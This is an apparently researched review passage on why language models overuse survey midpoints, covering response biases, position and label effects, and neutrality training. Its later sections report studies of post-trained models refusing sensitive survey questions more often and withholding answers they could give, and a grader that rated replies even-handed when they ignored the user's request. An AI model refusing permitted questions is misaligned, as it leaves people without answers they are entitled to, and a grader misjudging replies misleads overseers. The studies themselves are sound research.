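More recent evidence suggests that desirability still affects models' answers. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models, one item per prompt. A single dimension accounted for 47.1% of the differences between the models' questionnaire scores. Models towards one end of it tended to agree more with socially desirable statements and less with statements about inner experience. Desirability, inner experience and four other properties of the items only partly explain the dimension,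 together accounting for 22.1% of the variation in how strongly items were related to it. The study does not replicate the earlier experiment, because it compared models with one another and did not vary the number of items in a prompt.

In the workplace audits, the text-writing models received all 68 items at once and still favoured the middle, although Salecha and colleagues' results might suggest that their answers would move to the desirable end. This could be because the models were answering as someone else, because the prompt told them not to adjust their answers to look good, or because the models or questions differed from those Salecha and colleagues used.

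Some models lean towards agreement, whether or not agreeing is desirable. In the October audit, Solar Decide Flash agreed far more than the employees did on both ordinary and reverse-keyed items. Microsoft-Decision-1 can give the opposite answer rather than a neutral one. It averaged 3.86 for "I usually resist new ideas", while the employees averaged 1.86. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė think that this model mostly misreads negated statements as positive ones.

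### Exaggerating the most common answer

*SocioBench* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) had models answer as 5,000 real respondents to the International Social Survey Programme, which covers more than 30 countries. The models matched the person's actual answer 30–40% of the time, compared with 22% for random guessing. For ten questions about family and health, the paper also compared how often people and four of the models chose each option.

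People's answers clustered on a few options, and the models' answers generally clustered even more, most strongly for Llama 3.3 70B. This is different from favoring the midpoint. If most people agree with a statement, a model that exaggerates the common answer will choose "agree" too often. It will overuse the midpoint only where the midpoint is already popular.

By contrast, Qwen3-32B spread its answers more evenly than people did. An even spread can make the average look neutral even when few answers are at the midpoint. Ten questions are too few to show which pattern is more common, but they show that models can differ from people in opposite ways on the same survey.

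### What the share of midpoints depends on

Midpoint use varies widely between models. In the August audit, the six Claude models chose the midpoint 23 to 27 percentage points more often than the employees did, while the five Gemini models chose it only 6 to 13 points more often. Models from the same developer can also differ, as OpenAI's four ranged from 10 to 28 points. Newer models may use less of the scale. In the October audit, the spread of answers to a typical item was 46% of the human spread for the median new model and 56% for the median older one. This difference is not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė made.

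The effect of the number of answer options is harder to determine. In the August audit, the models' answers differed most from the employees' on the work engagement questionnaire, the only one with seven options. The median model's spread on these items was 47% of the human spread, compared with 55% on the five-point work performance items. Because the questionnaires differed in both topic and number of options, either could explain the gap. Topic clearly affects refusals, as the European Social Survey questions show, but neither audit included questions as controversial as those.

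A model's answers also depend on whose answer the prompt requests. Plisiecki and colleagues gave models the same items twice, once without saying who was answering and once with an instruction to answer as a typical human. On items about inner experience, such as mental imagery and empathy, the models disagreed with one another much more when the prompt specified no identity, evidently because they represent a typical person more similarly than they represent themselves. A midpoint share measured with personas is therefore a poor estimate of how often a model would choose the midpoint when answering as itself.

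## The view that the middle answer is a response habit

On this view, a language model chooses the midpoint because of the form of the question rather than its content. Models do have strong habits of this kind, and one appears even when there is no opinion question to answer. But most of the habits researchers have measured favour one end of a scale, one label or the last option in a list. The main method for detecting these habits cannot detect a bias towards the middle.

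### A preference with no opinion behind it

The items in a questionnaire differ in content but usually share a format: an instruction, a statement and a numbered list of options. If training has made 3 a likely choice from any list that runs from 1 to 5, this preference will affect every item, especially those whose content gives the model little reason to choose another option. Under this explanation, the model need not be saving effort, as people do when they satisfice, or have any view of the topic.

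In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Ansari (2026) measured what models choose when the content gives them no reason to prefer any answer. The prompt asked for a random whole number between 1 and some maximum, and Ansari calculated the probability of each answer directly. With a maximum of 5, the most probable answer was 3 in 30 of 33 tests of post-trained models. The median probability of 3 was about 88% for these models, compared with 32% for base models and 20% for a fair draw. The post-trained models almost never chose 1 or 5. A model can therefore strongly prefer the middle number without holding a moderate opinion.

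The preference for the midpoint does not hold for longer ranges. Between 1 and 10, the most probable answer was 7 in 28 of 33 tests, and between 1 and 100, the most common top answer was 42. Post-trained models avoid the ends of a range and favour certain numbers inside it, and in a range of five the favourite happens to be the midpoint. Survey options also usually have labels, such as "neither agree nor disagree", which may make a model more or less likely to choose an option regardless of its number.

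### Adding a middle option to survey questions

*Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses* (Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier, 2025) tested the effect of form on real survey questions. It gave nine post-trained models 62 questions from the World Values Survey, on topics such as trust in people and confidence in institutions. The models ranged from the very small Llama 3.2 1B to Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and all are now old. Each model answered every question 25 times in its original form and 25 times in each of eleven altered forms, for a total of 167,400 interviews. The prompt told the model to pick one option and reply only with its label.

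Some of Rupprecht and colleagues' alterations changed the question's wording by adding typing errors, replacing words with synonyms or paraphrasing the sentence. Others reversed the order of the options, removed "don't know" or added a plea not to refuse. The researchers also removed the middle option from scales with an odd number of options and added one, such as "neutral", to scales with an even number. They used a language model to write the added options and checked them by hand.

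Adding a midpoint to a four-point scale moved the average answers of all nine models towards the centre. Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral 7B showed this shift on scales of every length, while the other models were inconsistent or unaffected at other lengths. Removing the "don't know" option made little difference to the larger models' answers, but those of Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B moved slightly towards the centre, perhaps because these models replaced one neutral answer with another.

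Using a binomial test, Rupprecht and colleagues also found that models chose the middle option significantly more often than they would if every option were equally likely, especially on longer scales. With eleven options, every model except Llama 3.2 1B chose the middle more often than any other option. This differs from Ansari's result for numbers from 1 to 10, so a preference for certain numbers probably does not explain the middle answers.

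### Why these results do not establish a habit

Adding a midpoint can move answers towards the centre even if they reflect a model's views. Suppose a model leans slightly towards agreeing with a statement. On a four-point scale, it chooses "agree" in all 25 runs, so its average is 0.5 points from the centre. With "neutral" available, it chooses that in 15 runs and "agree" in 10, so its average is 0.4 points from the centre. The model's view has not changed, but five options can record a weak leaning more precisely than four. People behave similarly. When Kankaraš and Capecchi removed the midpoint from personality items, most people who had chosen it switched to a plain "agree" or "disagree".

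The binomial test uses a weak benchmark. Equal use of five options would put 20% of answers in the middle, but people often exceed that. When Sturgis and colleagues asked British respondents about the European Commission, about 30% chose the middle of five options. In a sample of 1,000 people, equal use would produce 200 middle answers, give or take about 13, so the test would count 300 as overwhelming evidence of a preference for the middle, even though that is the rate found among these human respondents.

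The test also assumes that the answers are independent, but the larger models usually gave the same answer across the 25 runs, and 25 copies of one answer are little more evidence than a single answer. The labels may also help explain the result for eleven options. The ten-point questions in the World Values Survey label only the two ends, so an added "neutral" option may have stood out as the only labeled one in between.

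A better benchmark is a group of people answering the same questions, but Rupprecht and colleagues did not include one. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė did in their workplace audits, and on average the models chose the midpoint more often than the employees. But the audits do not show that the form of the question caused the difference, because the models were playing people who had been described to them.

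### Preferences for positions and labels

Reversing the order of the options gave the clearest evidence that models respond to form. All nine models that Rupprecht and colleagues tested chose the same option more often when it came last than when it came first, a pattern known as recency bias. Llama 3.1 8B chose it more than 20 times as often. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reports a bias in the same direction in a small model, Phi-3-mini. Reversing the options moved Phi-3-mini's average answers by about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, equivalent to 0.8 points on a five-point scale.

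Recency bias favours an end of the scale, so it does not explain midpoint answers. To test whether models prefer the middle position, researchers have to move the neutral option elsewhere in the list, because reversing five options leaves the third in place. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) describes such a test, using questions about social bias with "unknown" as one of the options. The model chose "unknown" 92.6% of the time when it came first and about 95% of the time in the other positions. Its answers to individual questions were less stable than these rates suggest. For 7.8% of the questions, the position determined whether the model chose "unknown" or took a side.

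Models can also prefer an option because of its label. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) tested 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, on 25 questions from a United States census survey about topics such as health insurance and employment. The models tended to choose whichever option was labelled A, even when it was not listed first. When the researchers averaged the answers over different orders of the options, the base models appeared to choose all options about equally often, whatever the question. On 19 of the 25 questions, even GPT-4's answers were closer to an equal spread than to the census results.

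Averaging over orders can itself create this balance. A model that always picks A would appear to choose every option equally often. Similarly, a model that always picks the top option appears neutral when researchers average two opposite orders. *GYROval* (2026), in its review of the methods, describes continuing disagreement among researchers about whether letters or positions matter more and which positions models favour.

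In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of such details with the effect of changing the persona. They gave 13 small open models two personality questionnaires, with five different personas. For each persona and item, they wrote five equivalent versions of the persona's description, the instructions, the item and the option symbols (such as 1 to 5, I to V or A to E). On the Big Five Inventory, answers to two prompts with the same meaning differed on average by about half a point to a full point on the five-point scale.

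In most of these models, changing the instructions or symbols moved the answers further than rewording the persona or the item. The persona mattered more in larger models, but even in the largest ones, the wording and symbols together explained more of the variation than the persona did on some items. Schwager and colleagues had no human comparison group, and they measured how far the answers moved, but not whether they moved towards the middle.

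Models can favour one label even in yes/no questions. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether models share the human tendency to agree. Five models classified legal texts in English, German and Polish. They first chose between two named options, such as "valid" and "void", and then answered the same questions in yes/no form. In English, they said "No" 31% to 203% more often than they had chosen the equivalent option. When Braun asked whether they disagreed that a clause was valid, four of the five again answered "No" more often than they had chosen options such as "void". Braun concluded that models lean towards "No" in English whether it means agreement or disagreement, and found no clear pattern in German or Polish.

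This conclusion depends on which answers are compared. A model that does not disagree that a clause is valid accepts that it is valid, so the matching answer in the first version is "valid", not "void". Another check is to combine the answers to the two opposite questions. A model that follows the content should say "No" to exactly one of "Do you agree?" and "Do you disagree?", so half of its answers should be "No". In Braun's English results, "No" makes up 51% of answers for GPT-4o but only 35% to 40% for the other four models, so those four lean towards "Yes". The models clearly contradict themselves, but the direction of their preference is uncertain.

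### Separating a trait from a directional bias

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff also paired opposite items in a much larger study, *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026). They gave a 300-item personality questionnaire to 56 post-trained models, ten of them proprietary, and compared the results with those of 20,993 people. The questionnaire measures five traits on a five-point scale, and 40% to 60% of the items for each trait are reverse-keyed. The models answered each item in a separate conversation, at temperature 0.

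They describe a respondent's answer *x* to an item as:

*x* = *m* + *k*(*θ* − *m*) + *b* + *ε*

- *m* is the midpoint of the scale.
- *θ* is the respondent's position on the trait.
- *k* is +1 for an ordinary item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one.
- *b* is directional response bias, a response style that favours one end of the scale or one labelled option.
- *ε* is random noise.

On a five-point scale, a respondent with a trait level of 4 and no bias answers 4 on ordinary items and 2 on reverse-keyed ones. A bias of 1 raises both answers, to 5 and 3, whereas a higher trait level would raise the first and lower the second.

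This makes it possible to estimate both. Let *F* be the respondent's average answer to the ordinary items and *R* the average answer to the reverse-keyed items, before any reverse scoring. With enough items the noise largely cancels out, which leaves:

*F* = *θ* + *b*

*R* = 2*m* − *θ* + *b*

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes the bias, and adding them removes the trait:

estimated trait = *m* + (*F* − *R*)/2

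estimated bias = (*F* + *R*)/2 − *m*

The equations also predict that *F* and *R* will be negatively correlated across respondents who differ mainly in the trait, and positively correlated across respondents who differ mainly in bias. For the five traits, the correlation was between −0.69 and −0.82 across people and between +0.61 and +0.81 across models.

If noise is negligible, the correlation *ρ* gives the share of the variation between respondents that comes from bias:

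share due to bias = (1 + *ρ*)/2

For neuroticism, the correlation was +0.68 across models and −0.82 across people, so bias accounts for 84% of the variation between models and 9% of the variation between people. Across all five traits, bias accounts for 81–90% of the variation between models and 9–16% of the variation between people.

Five models gave the same number for all 300 items, but the correlations stayed positive when these models were excluded. Larger open models were only slightly less biased than smaller ones, and the trend was not statistically significant. The proprietary models were less biased; their typical bias matched that of people on agreeableness and conscientiousness but was about twice as large on openness and extraversion.

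Some models leaned towards agreement and others towards disagreement. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, had found only a lean towards agreement, but they tested just three models. Halving their measure gives the bias in Meyer and colleagues' equation, which was 0.3 for GPT-4 and 0.75 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, compared with about zero for the average person. In the October workplace audit, the median text-writing model differed from the employees by only 0.21 human standard deviations on a similar measure.

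The 81–90% figure is bias's share of the differences between models, not its share of each model's answer. Suppose the standard deviation across models is 0.2 for the trait and 0.5 for the bias. Bias then accounts for 0.25/(0.04 + 0.25), or 86%, of the variation, partly because the models' traits are so similar. The trait estimates for Meyer and colleagues' models cluster near the midpoint. This could mean that the models ignored the items' content or that they all have similar, moderate profiles.

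Questionnaires without reverse-keyed items cannot separate trait from bias. Meyer and colleagues compared 29 personality and risk measures and found that models' answers seemed most consistent on those with the fewest reverse-keyed items. The correlation between the share of reverse-keyed items and apparent consistency was −0.95 for models and −0.41 for people. On balanced measures, the models' consistency fell to around zero. They did not test value questionnaires, but some of these also lack reverse-keyed items, so a biased model could appear to have consistent values on them.

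### Why the method misses a midpoint habit

The table applies the two estimates to four invented respondents on a balanced five-point questionnaire.

| Respondent | *F* | *R* | Estimated trait | Estimated bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Always answers 3 out of habit | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Has a moderate view and answers 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Has a trait of 5 but moves each answer halfway to the midpoint | 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 |

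For the respondent who always answers 4, the estimated trait is 3 + (4 − 4)/2 = 3 and the estimated bias is (4 + 4)/2 − 3 = 1. An ordinary score would also be 3, but the bias estimate shows that the respondent got it by agreeing with everything.

The respondent who always answers 3 out of habit again has an estimated trait of 3, but an estimated bias of 0. The respondent with a considered moderate view gets the same estimates. The method cannot tell them apart because a pull towards the midpoint favours neither end of the scale. It also misses the last respondent's habit and makes their trait appear weaker than it is. Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that their equation leaves out midpoint tendencies. Adding a term for scale compression would require more information than *F* and *R* provide.

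Their findings therefore explain some neutral scores, but not why a model would choose the neutral answer. A model that agrees with every item on a balanced questionnaire may score near the middle without ever choosing the midpoint. If a model chooses the midpoint on most items, a bias estimate near zero does not show that its answers reflect a view.

The workplace audits have the same problem. In October, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found that every model's answers to ordinary and reverse-keyed items differed less than the employees' answers did. In Meyer and colleagues' equation, the gap *F* − *R* equals 2(*θ* − *m*), so a small gap could come from a moderate trait or from compressed answers.

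### Unreliable measurement or no view

The main reply to the habit view is that format effects show only that a questionnaire is a poor measure, so the model may still have values. People's answers also depend on the format, and some people agree with two opposite statements. Survey researchers respond by improving their questions rather than concluding that people have no opinions. A model's preference for one label may be correctable too. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) draws on earlier work suggesting that researchers can often remove such preferences through calibration, for instance by measuring them on an input without content.

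Evidence also suggests that content affects models' answers. When Rupprecht and colleagues altered the prompt, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave exactly the same distribution of answers in more than half of cases. Plisiecki and colleagues found that differences between models' questionnaire scores were partly related to what the items were about, such as inner experience. A habit that depended only on the format would not produce this pattern.

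Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) separated content from bias more directly in *Machine individuality*. Ten models rated more than 100,000 words on properties such as concreteness and morality, five times each. On average, 32.1% of the variation in ratings came from judgements all the models shared, and another 16.9% came from a model's own judgements of particular words. The second figure excludes random noise and any general tendency to give high or low ratings. Models can therefore have consistent, individual responses to content as well as response biases. But rating how concrete a word is does not involve taking sides, so the study cannot show that models have views on contested values.

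Despite this reply, a researcher cannot treat a 3, the midpoint of the scale, as evidence of a moderate view if the format can distort answers. Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, gave three small models the same questions with fixed options, with agreement scales and without any options. The format changed how biased the models seemed and sometimes reversed their ranking.

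In one example, a girl finds her maths class too easy, while a boy fears failing because maths is too hard. The question is who is bad at maths, and the test counts "the boy" as correct. Gemma 3 12B answered correctly in free text, but it chose "undetermined" from the list and strongly disagreed with the statement that the boy is bad at maths, so the fixed formats hid an answer it could give. Llama 3.1 8B chose "the girl" from the list, gave a 3 on the agreement scale and wrote "Neither of them" in free text. The 3 could come from a habit of choosing the midpoint, but the free-text answer was neutral too, as we would expect if training had taught the model to avoid such judgements about people.

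## The view that training makes models neutral

Developers train their models not to take sides on contested questions, and this training may carry over to questionnaires. If so, a midpoint answer or a refusal reflects a rule for assistants rather than a view of the topic or a habit in how the model uses rating scales. Studies have found that many models refuse more often after post-training, and that one model's text became more balanced. The effect on midpoint answers is less clear, and on political tests post-trained models often score further from the centre than base models do.

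### What developers ask for

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how the company's models should behave. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*, which presented the first version in 2024, lists default behaviours such as "Assume an objective point of view", "Don't try to change anyone's mind" and "Express uncertainty". TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* quotes the February 2025 version's aim of "fairly representing significant viewpoints from reliable sources without imposing an editorial stance".

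OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives a neutral political stance as an example of a default, which is a behaviour that the model keeps unless someone overrides it. Some defaults can be overridden only by an explicit instruction. Others can also be overridden by context, so a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly allows it to swear. A questionnaire's instruction to "choose one of these options" does not clearly tell the model to drop its neutrality, so models may differ in whether they treat a survey as permission to give an opinion.

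OpenAI also tests for political bias. For *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), it wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five questions per topic that ranged from charged liberal to charged conservative wording. GPT-5 graded models' replies for five kinds of bias, including presenting political opinions as the model's own and declining to discuss a political question without a valid reason. The ideal reply therefore covers the legitimate viewpoints and adds no opinion. OpenAI found that refusals were rare and that personal opinions were among the most common faults. It says it built the evaluation to train its models as well as to test them.

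In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic asks for balanced information on contested political questions and tells Claude not to volunteer opinions on the most heated ones. Claude may decline to share a view while acknowledging that it has one, so a refusal under this rule does not mean it has no view. Anthropic also grades models on how evenly they treat opposing political requests. In *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the company checked its automated graders against GPT-5 on 250 prompts. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of replies as even-handed when one sounded neutral and helpful but did not do what the user had asked.

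A US executive order from July 2025 tells federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into these models' answers unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them. The order covers only what agencies buy, but a company that sells the same model to other customers has a reason to follow it for them too.

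All these rules leave open what a neutral reply looks like. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, distinguish several kinds. If someone asks how much of the budget should go to schools, a model can refuse to answer, avoid the question by describing what schools do, or present all reasonable views, which they call reasonable pluralism. They suggest that developers could train for each of these, for example by rewarding replies that avoid political questions. OpenAI and Anthropic both aim mainly for the third kind of reply, which is hard to give when a questionnaire accepts only a number from 1 to 5.

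### How a rule about conversation could reach a questionnaire

Developers teach many of these behaviours through preference training, which in its original form has three steps:

1. The model writes two replies to the same prompt, and a rater picks the better one. The rater may be a person or another model that applies written rules.
2. A second model, called the reward model, learns from many such choices to give each reply a score, *r*.
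3. The developer trains the language model to write replies with high scores without moving too far from how it wrote before.

A newer method, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the reward model but pursues the same goal. In both cases, the ideal result is:

new probability of a reply ∝ old probability × e^(*r*/*β*)

The constant *β* sets how strongly training holds the model to its old behaviour. Suppose that a model starts with a probability of 20% for each of five answers, and that "neither agree nor disagree" scores 1.5*β* higher than the others because it resembles the balanced replies that training rewarded. Training then multiplies that answer's probability by about 4.5 before rescaling, so it ends up at 53%, while each of the others falls to 12%. This can happen even if no rater has seen a questionnaire, as long as the reward for balanced paragraphs extends to a balanced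 option.

Raters may favour neutral replies even without a rule telling them to. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a study by Andrew Hall and two co-authors in which users saw a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models. A small change to the prompt made many models more neutral, and more users trusted the result. If raters have similar tastes, training on their choices will reward neutral replies. But users who trust a neutral paragraph may not care whether a model picks 3 or 4 on a questionnaire.

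*The Political Preferences of LLMs* (Rozado, 2024) shows that training on text can change test scores. Rozado trained three versions of GPT-3.5: one on left-leaning magazines and books, one on right-leaning ones, and one, called DepolarizingGPT, on writing that tries to integrate both sides. On political tests, the first two moved left and right respectively, and DepolarizingGPT scored closer to the centre on average than the other two. The training data also included artificial answers to political questions, so the training was fairly similar to the tests. An average score near the centre also does not show how often the model chose a neutral option.

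If training is the cause, neutral answers should become more common after post-training, and they should be most common on topics that the rules cover. The workplace audits fit this poorly, because the models overused the midpoint on questions about change at work, which are not political. A rule about politics could explain this only if it also affected answers on topics far from politics.

A rise in midpoint answers after post-training would not be enough to show that training makes models neutral. Post-training also made Ansari's models much more likely to choose 3 when asked for a random number from 1 to 5, where there are no sides to take. Researchers need to show that the rise is larger on contested questions than on harmless ones.

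### Midpoints before and after post-training

The closest study to a direct comparison is several years old. In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether nine models react to changes in survey questions as people do. They wrote 2,578 pairs of questions, each an original and an altered version, based on surveys by the Pew Research Center in the United States. Each model answered every question 50 times at temperature 1.

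In 126 of the pairs, the versions differed only in whether they had a middle option. An example is a question about the size of the American military, with or without the option "kept about as is". When people lose the middle option, they tend to move to the moderate options next to it. Tjuatja and colleagues' odd/even measure is the size of this move:

odd/even effect = share of moderate answers without the middle option − share with it

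Suppose a model chooses the middle option in 40% of its answers, each of the two moderate options in 25% and each of the two ends in 5%. If all the middle answers move to the moderate options when the middle is removed, the moderate share rises from 50% to 90%, an effect of 40 points. If they all move to the ends, the effect is 0. A large effect therefore suggests that the model used the middle option and stayed near it after it was removed. The effect cannot be larger than the share of middle answers unless the ends lose answers when the middle is removed.

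The table gives the averages in percentage points. The figure for random answers is calculated from the number of options, because the two moderate options would get 40% of random answers on a five-point scale and 50% on a four-point scale.

| Model | Base model | Post-trained chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1.1 | 20.1 |
| Llama 2 13B | −3.5 | 21.3 |
| Llama 2 70B | 12.2 | 26.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | not tested | 25.0 |
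| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | not tested | 2.0 |
| Random answers (expected) | 10 | 10 |

In all three sizes of Llama 2, the effect was larger in the chat version, which Meta had trained on human feedback. The chat models' effects were at least about twice the level expected from random answering. The largest base model was close to the random level, and the two smaller ones were well below it. Among the models trained on human feedback, only GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct had an effect that was not significantly different from zero. Solar, a version of Llama 2 70B trained to follow instructions but not on human feedback, reached 17.5, so some of the increase may not require human feedback.

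This fits the view that post-training draws models to the middle, but it is weak evidence that a neutrality rule is responsible. The base models may have been poor at answering. The answers of the two smaller ones depended heavily on the order of the options, and a model that chooses by position instead of content will not switch from the middle option to the ones next to it as a person would. Post-training could have increased the effect by teaching the models to respond to the content of the options.

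The smaller chat models were also sensitive to scrambled letters inside words, which hardly affect people. Scrambling changed the share of moderate answers by 16 points in the 7B chat model and 14 points in the 13B one, not much less than removing the middle option did. The change was small and not significant for the 70B chat model, so that model's result is more convincing.

The study has two other limits as evidence about neutrality. Tjuatja and colleagues do not report the effect separately for contested and uncontested topics, the comparison that would point to a rule. They also repeated each question until the model gave a valid answer, which removes refusals. They wanted to include GPT-4 but found it extremely difficult to get valid answers from it, which they thought was probably because of OpenAI's guardrails. The study therefore leaves out the model that training had perhaps affected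 most. Later work on midpoints has not filled the gap. Rupprecht and colleagues, for instance, tested only post-trained models.

### Partisan text before and after post-training

*The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) examined a model's internals as well as its text. It compared the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with the Instruct version, which Meta post-trained using example replies and DPO. Tam gave both versions the same 84 sentence openings, such as "Abortion access in America should be..." and "The best way to cook a steak is...".

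The base model often took a side, though not always the same one. It wrote that abortion access should be "a right, not a privilege" and that Medicare for All would "be a disaster for the American people". The Instruct model called abortion access "a complex and sensitive topic" and began to list arguments for and against. Tam reports balanced text on all 84 prompts, and gives examples but no separate score for balance.

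Tam measured what happened inside the model using the long list of numbers it produces for a text at each of its layers. In earlier work with the Instruct model, Tam had trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell Republican from Democratic members of Congress using the numbers the model produced for their 190,491 tweets. The probe defines a direction in the space of these numbers, and a text's partisan score is its position along that direction. Republican tweets averaged 0.080 and Democratic tweets averaged −0.086.

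The base model's scores for the 84 prompts ranged from −0.5 to 1.253, and the Instruct model's ranged from −0.011 to 0.388, so the range shrank more than fourfold. Much of this is due to one prompt, about the conservative Heritage Foundation, whose score of 1.253 was almost five standard deviations above the base model's average. The standard deviation, which depends less on any single prompt, still fell more than threefold, from 0.235 to 0.07.

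Post-training did not remove the partisan direction. Tam broke the model's internal numbers down into thousands of features and found five that respond to recognizable political content, such as attacks on President Biden. Some of these features were active on some of the 84 prompts in the base model, but none were active on any prompt in the Instruct model. Tam then artificially added individual features while the models were writing. With the feature for attacks on Biden added, the base model wrote that federal diversity programmes were "a joke", while the Instruct model still described what the programmes were for.

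Tam concludes that post-training cut the link between the model's partisan knowledge and the text it generates, while leaving the knowledge in place. The cut cannot be complete, because Tam had earlier made the same Instruct model reverse its stance by pushing it along the whole partisan direction. Single features were apparently too weak to have this effect. A post-trained model can therefore answer a questionnaire neutrally and still have internal structure that could support a partisan answer. This does not mean that the neutral answer hides a sincere opinion, since a model needs to represent both parties' language to predict it.

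The study is limited to one small model from 2024. Tam trained the probe on the Instruct model and acknowledges that the base model's scores may therefore not measure partisanship at all. The Instruct model's scores do not directly measure its stance either. They centre on 0.169, which is on the Republican side, although the model's text did not lean right. Tam traces about two-thirds of this offset to a constant from the tweets used in the analysis, and part of the rest to a formal style with numbered points.

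Some of the narrower range may reflect the assistant's standard writing style and have little to do with politics. The Instruct model used only 244 different features across the prompts, compared with the base model's 706, so its internal states became more uniform in general. It also lists perspectives on non-political topics such as steak, which it calls "a matter of personal preference".

### Refusals that rise with training

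Refusals are easier to trace to post-training because some developers release versions of a model from several stages of post-training. In *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026) gave 26 models 864 questions from the World Values Survey and the Arab Opinion Index. They asked for answers about 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa, with and without a persona, in English and in local languages. They classified 47 questions as harmless, 788 as moderate and 29 as sensitive. The sensitive questions covered topics such as gender equality, domestic violence and the acceptance of gay people.

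Post-trained models refused 23.9% of the sensitive questions and 12.4% of the harmless ones, while base models almost never refused. In the 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3, an open model, refusals of sensitive questions rose from 9.3% after the model had learned from example replies to 18.6% after DPO and 35.7% after a final stage of reinforcement learning. If training makes models neutral, we would expect refusals to increase with more training and to be more common on sensitive questions than on harmless ones, as they were here.

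The last step is harder to explain as training in neutrality, because this kind of reinforcement learning rewards results that a computer can check, such as a correct answer in mathematics. The additional refusals may therefore be a side effect. The stage of training predicted how many more sensitive than harmless questions a model refused, but the model's size did not. A high refusal rate is not inevitable, since GPT-5 refused both kinds of question at almost the same rate.

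Zahraei and colleagues then asked what a model would have answered if it had not refused. They took the probabilities of the valid options at the first token of the refusal, rescaled them to add up to 1 and calculated the average answer, *ŷ*. They compared it with the average answer in the country's survey, *y*:

score = 1 − |*ŷ* − *y*| / (highest option − lowest option)

On sensitive questions, the answers the models withheld were slightly closer to public opinion than the ones they gave. The average score was 0.718 when they refused and 0.690 when they answered, a gap of about a quarter of a point on a ten-point question. Zahraei and colleagues call this the alignment veto, meaning that the model has formed an accurate estimate but its safety training blocks it.

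The gap may partly reflect which questions the models refused. They refused questions about gay people most often but were reasonably accurate when they did answer them, while they readily answered questions about gender equality and did badly. So the refused questions may have been easier to predict. A model that spreads probability over several options will also produce an average near the centre of the scale, which is seldom far from a national average. When Zahraei and colleagues widened the sensitive group to 222 questions, the difference in average scores did not reappear. They attribute this to safety training targeting only a narrow set of topics.

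Their experiments on refusals are stronger evidence. By strengthening or weakening an internal direction linked to refusal, they could make a model always refuse or never refuse. When they removed the direction, the model gave the answer that its probabilities had indicated. A refusal can therefore hide an answer that the model would otherwise give. But that answer was usually an estimate of opinion in some country rather than a view of the model's own, and the study did not count midpoint answers.

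### Neutral labels for other people's opinions

If training makes models cautious about taking sides, that caution might also affect how they read other people's opinions. Richard Rogers and Xiaoke Zhang noticed this possibility when they used GPT-3.5 to sort more than 14,000 posts about the war in Ukraine from the Chinese social network Weibo into pro-Russian, pro-Ukrainian and neutral. The model labeled most of them neutral, but experts who read the posts closely changed many of those labels to pro-Russian.

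In *A bias towards neutrality?*, Rogers and Zhang (2025) repeated the task with Llama 2, Mistral, Qwen 1.5 and Falcon. An earlier study had ranked these four models by how often they refused to complete phrases that invite stereotypes, such as "why do older men", with Llama 2 refusing most often and Falcon least. All four labelled more posts as neutral than the experts did, and the more often a model had refused in the earlier study, the more posts it labelled as neutral.

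This is only suggestive. Two rankings of four models would match by chance one time in 24, and the models differed little in neutral labels but greatly in refusals. Falcon often completed the offensive phrases, yet it was nearly as likely as Llama 2 to label a post neutral. If a model with much less safety training gives almost the same result, safety training is unlikely to be the main cause.

Some labels may have a simpler explanation, which is that the instructions defined neutral posts as factual updates that do not assign blame. For example, one post that the experts reclassified reported that Hungary would not support sanctions on Russian nuclear energy. A model that follows the definition will label this post neutral, though a reader who knows the pattern of Russian propaganda may see a side in the choice of that fact. Rogers and Zhang did not test base models, and doing so would have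 helped to distinguish caution from poor reading.

### Assistants that move away from the centre

The main evidence against this view comes from political tests, where post-training seems to move models away from the centre. Between December 2023 and January 2024, Rozado gave 11 tests to 24 conversational models, ten times each. Most of the tests placed the models left of centre. On the Political Compass Test, whose axes run from −10 to 10, they averaged −3.7 on the economic axis and −4.2 on the social axis. Five base models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families scored close to the centre.

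But the base models' scores are poor evidence of neutrality. They were almost indistinguishable from those of a program that picked answers at random. On average, 42% of the base models' responses were invalid, and Rozado's hand coding of their answers matched the automatic coding only 56% of the time. Rozado calls the base models' results inconclusive and thinks their scores are near the centre because opposite answers cancel out. Tam's base model shows how that can happen in text, since it produced passages praising some left-wing causes and attacking others.

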